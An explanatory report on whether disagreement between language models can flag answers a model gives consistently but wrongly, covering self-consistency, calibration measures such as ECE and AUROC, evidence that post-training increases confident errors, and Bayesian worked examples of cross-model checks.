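# Can disagreement between models flag confident but unreliable answers?

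## What do self-consistency, calibration and epistemic uncertainty mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask such models about medicine, law, history and many other subjects, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to attach a number to an answer so that readers know how far to trust it. A common approach is to ask the same model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. A newer approach is to ask other models as well.

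The correct answer to "Is 3691 a prime number?" is yes. Suppose a user asks one model this question in ten separate conversations and gets "No" every time, then asks four models from other developers and gets "Yes" from all four. The ten identical replies make "No" look reliable, but the other models' answers cast doubt on it. These counts are invented, but the example is based on a real one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a model of that time answering "No" three times out of three. It wrongly claimed twice that 7 and 13 divide the number and once that 7 and 19 do. A second model answered "Yes".

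A model's replies can vary from one run to the next because of how it turns probabilities into text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a process called decoding picks one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as a source of variation in its own right. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Greedy decoding would in principle produce the same answer every time, whatever the model had learned, so a test of consistency needs sampling.

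Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) computes it as n/K, where n is the number of times the most frequent answer appears and K is the number of samples. The "No" about 3691 scores 10/10, or 1.0. The score depends on which answers are counted as the same. For example, the three replies in the real case give the same verdict but different reasons. For long answers, which rarely match exactly, researchers instead use the average similarity in meaning between samples.

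*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) provides the terms for comparing answers across models. The reference model is the one whose answer the user sees and whose reliability is in question. The auxiliary models answer the same question for comparison, and a set of models used in this way is an ensemble. Cross-model disagreement is how far the reference model's answers differ in meaning from those of the auxiliary models, regardless of wording. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which count as one answer.

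The repeated "No" is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly all samples or with very high probability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, contrast it with ignorance, where the model lacks the answer and its probabilities spread over several candidates. The reference model's own output shows signs of ignorance but little or no sign of a confident error, so detecting the error requires information from another source.

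Self-consistency and agreement between models can combine in four ways. In the table, agreement means the reference model's most frequent answer matches the answer most auxiliary models give.

| | Auxiliary models agree | Auxiliary models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| High self-consistency | Often an easy question with a right answer, but a shared error (the same wrong answer from several models) looks identical | A possible confident error; repeated sampling alone gives no warning |
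| Low self-consistency | A hard question on which the reference model only sometimes reaches the common answer, or an open question with several good answers | Often plain ignorance; repeated sampling already gives a warning |

The rest of this report concerns answers that a model gives consistently but that auxiliary models disagree with. This disagreement does not show that the auxiliary models are right. Hamidieh and colleagues give an example in which two models each repeat a different wrong answer to the same factual question. Low self-consistency does not show that an answer is wrong, either. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but got wrong in several samples at a higher temperature. They conclude that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

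### Three kinds of confidence signal

"Confidence" can refer to at least three different measurements on a language model, and they need not match.

A user can ask a model how sure it is, and the model can write "90%" or "highly likely". Ding takes the mean of ten such self-ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking for a rating works on any model that produces text. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing makes it match how often the model is right unless developers train the model for this purpose.

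The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are a second signal. Gorbett and Jana use the question of when the United States entered the Second World War, to which Llama-3-8B answered "1942" instead of 1941. By this measure, the model's confidence is the probability it gave to the token "1942". For longer answers, researchers average over the tokens or compute the entropy at each position, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. These numbers describe a particular string of tokens rather than the claim it expresses, so two wordings of the same fact split the probability between them. Yang and colleagues point out that companies that sell access to their models over the internet often do not release the probabilities.

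The third signal is consistency across samples. Measuring it requires only the text of the answers, but the model has to generate several of them. According to Yang and colleagues, some methods that sample repeatedly take 2 to 20 times as much computation as generating a single answer, or more.

For very short answers, the second and third signals are closely related. Suppose a reply begins with "No" with probability 0.9 and with "Yes" with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, about 90 samples in 100 will begin with "No". Sampling at temperature 0.5 in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so about 99 samples in 100 will begin with "No". The model is the same in both cases, so a self-consistency figure means little without the temperature used to measure it.

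One widely used measure, P(True), combines the first two kinds. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by whether more knowledge would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data. Yang and colleagues give "She watched the man with binoculars" as an example of vague input. The sentence leaves open who had the binoculars, and more training cannot resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Yang and colleagues also mention a model whose training ended before 2023. When asked what team Lionel Messi plays for, it may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, an error that newer data would fix.

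The Messi case also shows why epistemic uncertainty is hard to estimate from a single model. The outdated model may well answer "Paris Saint-Germain" in ten samples out of ten, but someone who knew when its training ended would have good reason to doubt the answer.

Writers on language models do not all use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in the same way. Hamidieh and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the unpredictability of the response under a given model, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about whether that model is the right one for the question. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, which describes their work for general readers, presents aleatoric uncertainty as how confident a model is in its own prediction. On that usage, a model that guesses among five dates for a battle has high aleatoric uncertainty, even though the battle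 has one date and the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way division too crude for language models, because the two kinds of uncertainty interact during text generation and are hard to separate afterwards. They instead classify uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding.

The scores are therefore only estimates of the quantities they are named after. The AU score is the variation among the reference model's own samples, the TU score is the dissimilarity between its samples and those of the auxiliary models, and the EU score is TU minus AU. All three are calculated from a handful of texts, so they can be wrong. For example, if a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will still all agree in about 60% of trials (0.95 to the tenth power). The comparison across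 models should also measure how far the reference model departs from an ideal model, but nobody has an ideal model, so Hamidieh and colleagues use a few available models instead.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If 600 are right, it is overconfident.

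The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
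|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.09. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it, such as the first bin here, show overconfidence.

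Self-consistency can be as high as 1, but it is not a probability of being right. Ding stresses that its minimum depends on the test. On a question with four options, some option must receive at least a quarter of the samples, even if the model picks at random. When the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the minimum is far lower. Ding still computes an ECE for self-consistency to check what happens when a system treats it as a probability.

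Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors. Of a hundred answers it gives with 95% confidence, about five are wrong, and those five have the same confidence score as the rest. Gorbett and Jana argue more broadly that even a well-calibrated model cannot detect its own errors by introspection. This is true of the confidence score itself, but it seems too strong if it covers every kind of self-check, since a model may rate its own answer as doubtful on a second look.

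### Ranking answers by risk

A user who wants to know which answers to check first needs only a score that ranks wrong answers ahead of right ones, not a calibrated probability. Ou and colleagues so treat ranking and calibration as separate goals with separate measures. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

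Imagine ten answers, six right and four wrong, with these confidences:

- right: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93
- wrong: 0.94, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90

There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except one (0.93 against 0.94), so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. The confidence scores rank the answers very well, but they are badly calibrated. Their average is 0.945, while only 60% of the answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.345 if all ten fall into one bin from 0.9 to 1.0. The reverse can also happen. A model that gave every one of these answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help find the errors. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because a tie counts as half a success.

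Ranking matters most for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the questions answered (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage), taking the most confident answers first. For the ten answers above, the risk is zero at 50% coverage, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Averaging the risk over the ten possible cut-offs gives an AURC of about 0.13, whereas an uninformative score would be expected to give 0.40, the overall error rate.

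That last figure is a reason to use the AURC with care. A model that errs on 5% of questions would have an AURC of about 0.05 with its answers in random order. The measure can therefore fairly compare two scores on the same answers, but not the same score across an easy test and a hard one. The AUROC does not depend on the error rate in this way, but it averages over all pairs, while a warning system has to work at one particular threshold.

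Self-consistency is also a coarse ranking score, because ten samples allow at most ten values. Every answer that the model repeats in all ten samples scores 1.0, whether it is right or wrong. Self-consistency can't rank the answers within that group, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by construction. The "No" about 3691 is in that group. Separating it from the correct answers requires another measurement, and cross-model disagreement is one candidate.

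## How often is a model sure of an answer and wrong?

The rate depends on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. In the experiments below, some small models, tested before the last stages of training, get about 3% of their confident answers wrong. A larger model gets about half of its confident answers to graduate-level science questions wrong. Most of these tests use hard or obscure questions, so the figures do not measure the error rate in everyday use.

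### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Ding's audit, published in July 2026, measures how well self-consistency predicts that an answer is right. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and two smaller versions, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano, on two tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The participants drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000. Ding counted a result as right when the most frequent answer matched the answer key.

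Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between self-consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. All twelve values were positive, so more consistent answers tended to be right more often. The correlation was lowest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, even though gpt-4.1 was the most consistent model on that test.

| Model on GPQA | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong | Share of all results that were wrong |
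|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

Trusting gpt-4.1 only when at least 80% of its samples agreed would have cut the error rate from 52% to 48%, which hardly justifies drawing 50 samples. These figures imply that about 37 of every 100 results were both highly consistent and wrong, or roughly seven in ten of the model's errors. The rule helped more with gpt-4.1-mini, lowering the error rate from 48% to 36%.

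Drawing more samples would not have exposed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who ran the question, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding gave gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. A reliable answer should keep the same content whatever its letter, but the most frequent choice did so on only 56% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and 35% for gpt-4.1-mini. Both models also chose "D" about 15% of the time regardless of what option D contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Fifty identical replies of "C" can therefore partly reflect the option's position. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this kind of false consistency without a second model.

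Other ways of estimating a single model's confidence did no better. On 50 GPQA questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The sample is too small to say which is best.

Self-consistency was more useful for deciding how much computation to spend. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8, with the same error rate. Routing inconsistent answers to a larger model, gpt-4.1, failed because it was no more accurate than the model it replaced. The routing system got at most 36% right, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for using gpt-4.1-mini every time. Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they appear to be averages over both tests, because gpt-4.1-mini scored about 52% on GPQA alone.

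The audit has several weaknesses. The participants did not log which version of each model they used or when, so the results may mix versions. Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, and a model that consistently gives the true answer to such a question counts as confidently wrong. Ding did not test models trained to reason at length. He did repeat part of the comparison on 48 questions with known versions of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. The larger model was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82 on average) but no more accurate. The gap in calibration was not statistically significant.

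A small check on newer models gave similar results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement among its own samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding drew only ten samples per question and could not control the temperature. Some of the wrong answers matched those of gpt-4.1. This is a problem for any comparison between models, and a later section discusses it.

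### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A confident error can come from a false belief, such as a mistake the model picked up from its training data. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of error, in which the model can produce the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. They call any factually wrong output a hallucination, as many researchers do.

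The researchers first selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put the same questions in slightly different settings. In one, the user is a child who wants help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. When the model answered incorrectly in these settings, the researchers measured its certainty using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers are spread across groups of answers with the same meaning.

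In 10% to 40% of these hallucinations, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest was about as prone to confident errors as a smaller version of the same model. The same errors also recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama on one test, 27% of the confident errors that appeared in either setting appeared in both, compared with about 4% for equally large random sets of hallucinations.

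A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the range at 9% to 43%. It also tested whether the models really had the knowledge in question by steering them, which means altering their internal activity to push it towards correct answers. Steering removed up to 22% of hallucinations on questions that a model had shown it could answer, but less than 8% on questions that it could not. Existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked less well on confident hallucinations than their average results suggested.

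These percentages are shares of errors, and the researchers chose prompts that would produce errors, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user meets one. If a model can answer a question correctly but a particular phrasing leads to an error, rephrasing the question may expose the error, whereas repeating the same prompt will not. Asking another model may also help. In the follow-up, Mistral, Llama and Gemma made different errors of this kind even on facts that all three could otherwise state correctly.

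### How post-training concentrates probability on one answer

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Several researchers suspect that post-training makes wrong answers look certain. Simhi and Itzhak's team found a hint of this in Mistral. About 20% of the base model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

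A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. A token that leads another by one point is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that leads by four points is about 55 times as probable. If there are only two candidates, a four-point lead means a probability of 98%. Training can therefore make a model look almost certain by widening the gap between scores, without making its top candidate more likely to be right.

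Post-training has several stages that can widen the gap:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Each example has a single target, so the model learns to move probability onto one answer even where it has no knowledge to support the choice.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, the loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Its slope is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every value of Δ. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so the objective has no point at which the model is sure enough. The pull does weaken, though. With β set to 1, the slope shrinks from 0.5 when Δ is 0 to about 0.02 when Δ is 4.
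- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt problems and rewards answers that an automatic checker accepts. A reward that depends only on being right gives the model no reason to keep its probabilities spread out when it is unsure.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing base and post-trained versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. They used greedy decoding and counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. The base models each gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers. The post-trained versions each gave 560 to 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions.

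That increase overstates the change in reliability, because the post-trained models also gave many more correct answers with high confidence. The fairer comparison is the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the same counts. It was 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the post-trained ones. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on about 5% or less of these answers, so only the base models were well calibrated at high confidence.

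For one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the developers of an open version called Tülu 3 released a copy after each stage. Huang and colleagues' results for these copies show the change step by step:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.8 |
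| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.9 |

Entropy falls at every stage, so the model gives its most likely first word a higher probability, and errors become more common among its confident answers. This is good evidence that post-training contributes to the increase and that no single stage is responsible for it.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format in which people use assistants, but their counts do not support this. When they removed the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18. The format thus accounts for about half of the increase over the base model for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen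 and 85% for LLaMA. Post-training may still be the underlying cause, since it teaches a model to respond to the format, but an assistant's confidence evidently depends a good deal on the format of the question.

The paper's exact numbers are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report the base Mistral model's accuracy as 52.3% over two tests, but elsewhere they give 28.5% on one and 45.1% on the other, and no average of those two can reach 52.3%. Post-training made the model more accurate in one set of figures and less accurate in the other. Both sets show a large rise in confident errors, and two human reviewers confirmed that 493 of 500 sampled errors were real, so the rise is much more certain than its size.

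Ding also mentions post-training as a possible reason for gpt-4.1's high consistency. He had no base version of the model to compare it with and leaves the cause open.

### Can a single model's own signals reveal its confident errors?

If post-training makes a model repeat its errors, repeated sampling should be much less useful as a test. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each confident error at a temperature of 0.7, and 68% of the errors in Mistral-7B and 72% in Qwen3-8B persisted. At most about 7% of the samples gave the right answer. Across all answers, semantic entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones.

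They then compared several detectors on the hardest group, answers with a probability of at least 0.95. For each model they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

| Detector | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Final-layer entropy measures how the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. A model that gives one token 96% can split the other 4% among a few alternatives or thousands, and that split gives some indication of whether the answer is right. But entropy is only slightly better than the answer's probability alone. With either measure, discarding the least certain fifth of the high-probability answers raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 75% to 78% and Qwen3-8B's from 74% to 79%. Both measures require access to the token probabilities.

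Huang and colleagues report a near-chance AUROC for self-consistency, but they also report two other measures that would imply almost perfect detection. The AUROC and these measures cannot both be right. The AUROC is more credible because it fits the other evidence, including a separate experiment in which voting over ten samples removed only 7% of the confident errors.

A developer might instead train a model to recognize its own errors. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics absent from the training set. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training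 to 0.73 after.

The models had mostly learned to predict their output consistency rather than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues computed output consistency as a score that is 1 when all the probability falls on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its output consistency is about 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, while its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows output consistency would be about the same in both cases.

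On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high when the model reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, even where the model gave the right option almost no probability. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency.

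The difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were similar to each other, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology was unlike the topics used in training. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence again tracked how consistent their outputs were. This is probably because a model can learn from experience how well it does on a familiar type of question, but on unfamiliar types it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it can't distinguish a firm false belief from a firm true one.

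Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to separate confident right answers from confident errors, and reached an AUROC of about 0.8. They trained and tested the classifiers on the same kinds of question, which is the setting where Yax and colleagues found that a model can track its accuracy. The result suggests that the model holds information about its errors that its answers do not reveal, but it is unknown whether the classifiers would work on a different subject. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so their findings may not apply to the largest systems.

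### Newer models

Most of the experiments so far used models from 2024 and 2025 or small open ones. But the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, says that "even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*).

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, gives 200 medical images to 16 models, including some of the strongest of 2026. For each image, a model must either make a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know". Higher confidence earns more points if the diagnosis is correct and loses more if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists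 scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses, so the gap in scores was largely due to models answering when they should have held back. Several would have scored much better by declining to answer more often. RadLE measures stated confidence, so it does not show whether the models would have repeated their wrong diagnoses.

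Training models to state their confidence more accurately has had mixed results. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models' stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training aimed at calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same clustering, at high values, after three kinds of confidence-aware reinforcement learning. An extra round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning spread the values out and lowered the calibration error. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites earlier work showing that ordinary reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

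In at least one case, consistency seems to have risen faster than accuracy. Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research had been supported. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that consistency rose from 80.2% with the free version in 2024 to 86.8% with GPT-5 mini in 2025, while accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. GPT-5 mini correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. If these figures are right, at least three quarters of the hypotheses were supported, and a program that always answered "yes" would have been perfectly consistent and nearly as accurate.

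All of these studies draw their samples within a short time or do not consider time at all. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and under different wordings. The chatbots were often accurate and had few failures of consistency. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the results by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, describes one such failure. On some days several chatbots correctly gave 2025 as the year of England's last major football trophy, and on other days they gave 2022. Ten samples taken within a minute might all have given 2022. They would come from the same version of the model and probably use the same search results, so their agreement could overstate how stable the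 answer is.

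## What does disagreement with other models say about a confident answer?

If a question has exactly one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Anyone can draw this conclusion without knowing the subject. How much the disagreement should lower trust in the reference model depends on how accurate the auxiliary model is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

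The same logic applies to a whole test. If two models answer 100 questions and differ on 40, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 40. They therefore made at least 40 errors between them, an average of at least 20 each. In general, the average error rate of two models is at least half their disagreement rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, express this as a limit on disagreement: two models that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anywhere from none of the questions to a fraction 2ε of them.

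For yes-or-no questions, *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) shows that two models' average error rate equals half their disagreement rate plus the share of questions they both get wrong. With more than two possible answers, models that disagree can both be wrong, which pushes their average error rate further above half their disagreement rate.

Disagreement between two graders sets a minimum for their average error rate, but that minimum can be far too low because it misses the errors they share. In an example from *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each compared two chatbots' answers in 25 cases and chose the better one or declared a tie. They gave different grades in 9 cases, so they made at least 9 errors in 50 grades, an average error rate of at least 18%. Measured against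 the votes of human experts, one grader made 10 errors and the other 11, an average error rate of 42%.

Corrada-Emmanuel also checked every possible tally of correct grades for the 25 cases. Under each one, at least one grader scored below 50% on at least one type of grade. This proves, without an answer key, that at least one grader fell short, but not which one. Agreement proves even less, because two experts who agree on everything could both be perfect or both be wrong throughout, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*.

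Agreement between models can still be evidence that an answer is right. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree.

### From disagreement to a probability of error

Bayes' rule compares how often the auxiliary model disagrees with wrong answers and how often it disagrees with right ones:

P(wrong | disagree) = P(disagree | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(disagree | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(disagree | right) × P(right)]

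Here "wrong" and "right" refer to the reference model's answer. In a hypothetical case, both models are right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

If the reference model is right, the auxiliary model disagrees whenever it is wrong, which is 30% of the time. If the reference model is wrong, the auxiliary model disagrees unless it makes the same mistake, so the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. The probability of error after disagreement is therefore 0.82 × 0.3 / (0.82 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.246/0.456, or about 54%. The same calculation for 1,000 questions looks like this:

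| Reference model | Auxiliary model | Do the answers match? | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 490 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 210 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 210 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | No | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | Yes | 54 |

The reference model is more likely to be wrong when the other models disagree with it. It is wrong on 300 of the 1,000 questions overall (30%), but on 246 of the 456 where the models disagree (54%) and 54 of the 544 where they agree (about 10%).

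That 54% error rate is a reason to check the answer when the models disagree, but not to replace it with the auxiliary model's answer. The two models are equally accurate, so the auxiliary model is also wrong on 246 of the 456 questions.

The result depends heavily on the auxiliary model's accuracy. If that model were right 90% of the time, disagreement would raise the probability of error to 80%. If it were right 40% of the time, disagreement would raise the probability to just 31%, because the model would disagree with right answers almost as often as with wrong ones.

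### What if the models find the same questions hard?

Assuming that the models' errors are independent is generous, since models trained on similar data may well struggle with the same questions. Suppose instead that the auxiliary model is right on only 30% of the questions the reference model gets wrong. If its overall accuracy is still 70%, it must be right on about 87% of the questions the reference model gets right. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they still give the same answer 60% of the time.

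The probability that the auxiliary model disagrees with a wrong answer is now 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Out of 1,000 questions, the two models give the same wrong answer on 126 instead of 54.

| | Independent errors | Dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that disagreement flags | 82% | 58% |
| Right answers that disagreement flags | 30% | 13% |
| Probability of error after disagreement | 54% | 66% |
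| Probability of error after agreement | 10% | 17% |

Dependence makes a warning more likely to be correct, because the auxiliary model rarely fails where the reference model succeeds. But more than two fifths of the errors now pass without a warning, so agreement between the models is less reassuring than it seems.

These assumptions are not extreme. They imply a correlation of 0.57 between the two models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two answers was better. The 60% figure could be too low, because in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With 87% in place of 60%, disagreement would flag only 39% of the errors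 in the dependent case.

Adding auxiliary models helps but has drawbacks. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for how often every model in a group gives the same wrong answer. The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty, which makes errors correlated, and that each question has one especially tempting wrong answer. A version of this statistical model that used the measured spread of wrong answers predicted the accuracy of the most common answer to within about 3 percentage points on average over seven tests.

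Using the figures from the dependent case, the formula implies that both models give the same wrong answer on 12.6% of questions. With four auxiliary models instead of one, all five models give the same wrong answer on 3.6% of questions, and the probability that a unanimous answer is wrong falls from 17% to about 7%. But because a single dissenting model triggers a warning, the share of right answers flagged rises from 13% to 28%.

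### Starting from a confident answer

The calculations so far started from an error rate of 30% over all questions. For an answer that the reference model repeats in nearly every sample, they should start from the error rate among such answers. In Ding's audit, that rate was 48% for gpt-4.1 on GPQA when at least 80% of samples agreed. If an auxiliary model disagreed with wrong and right answers in this group at the rates of the independent case, disagreement would raise the probability of error from 48% to 72%, and agreement would lower it to 19%. At the rates of the dependent case, the probability would be 81% after disagreement and 31% after agreement.

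Those rates may not carry over to confident answers. A model could repeat an error because it learned a common misconception from its training data, and other models would have learned it too. Disagreement would then flag a smaller share of confident errors than of errors in general. However, Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest AU scores and found higher EU scores for the wrong answers than for the right ones. So in their tests, comparing models still helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones when self-consistency no longer did.

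### Does disagreement show that the model is miscalibrated?

Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so a single answer, such as the repeated "No" about 3691, cannot be miscalibrated. If we treat self-consistency as the probability of being right, a model whose self-consistency is close to 1 across a group of answers is overconfident on that group if only 60% of them are right.

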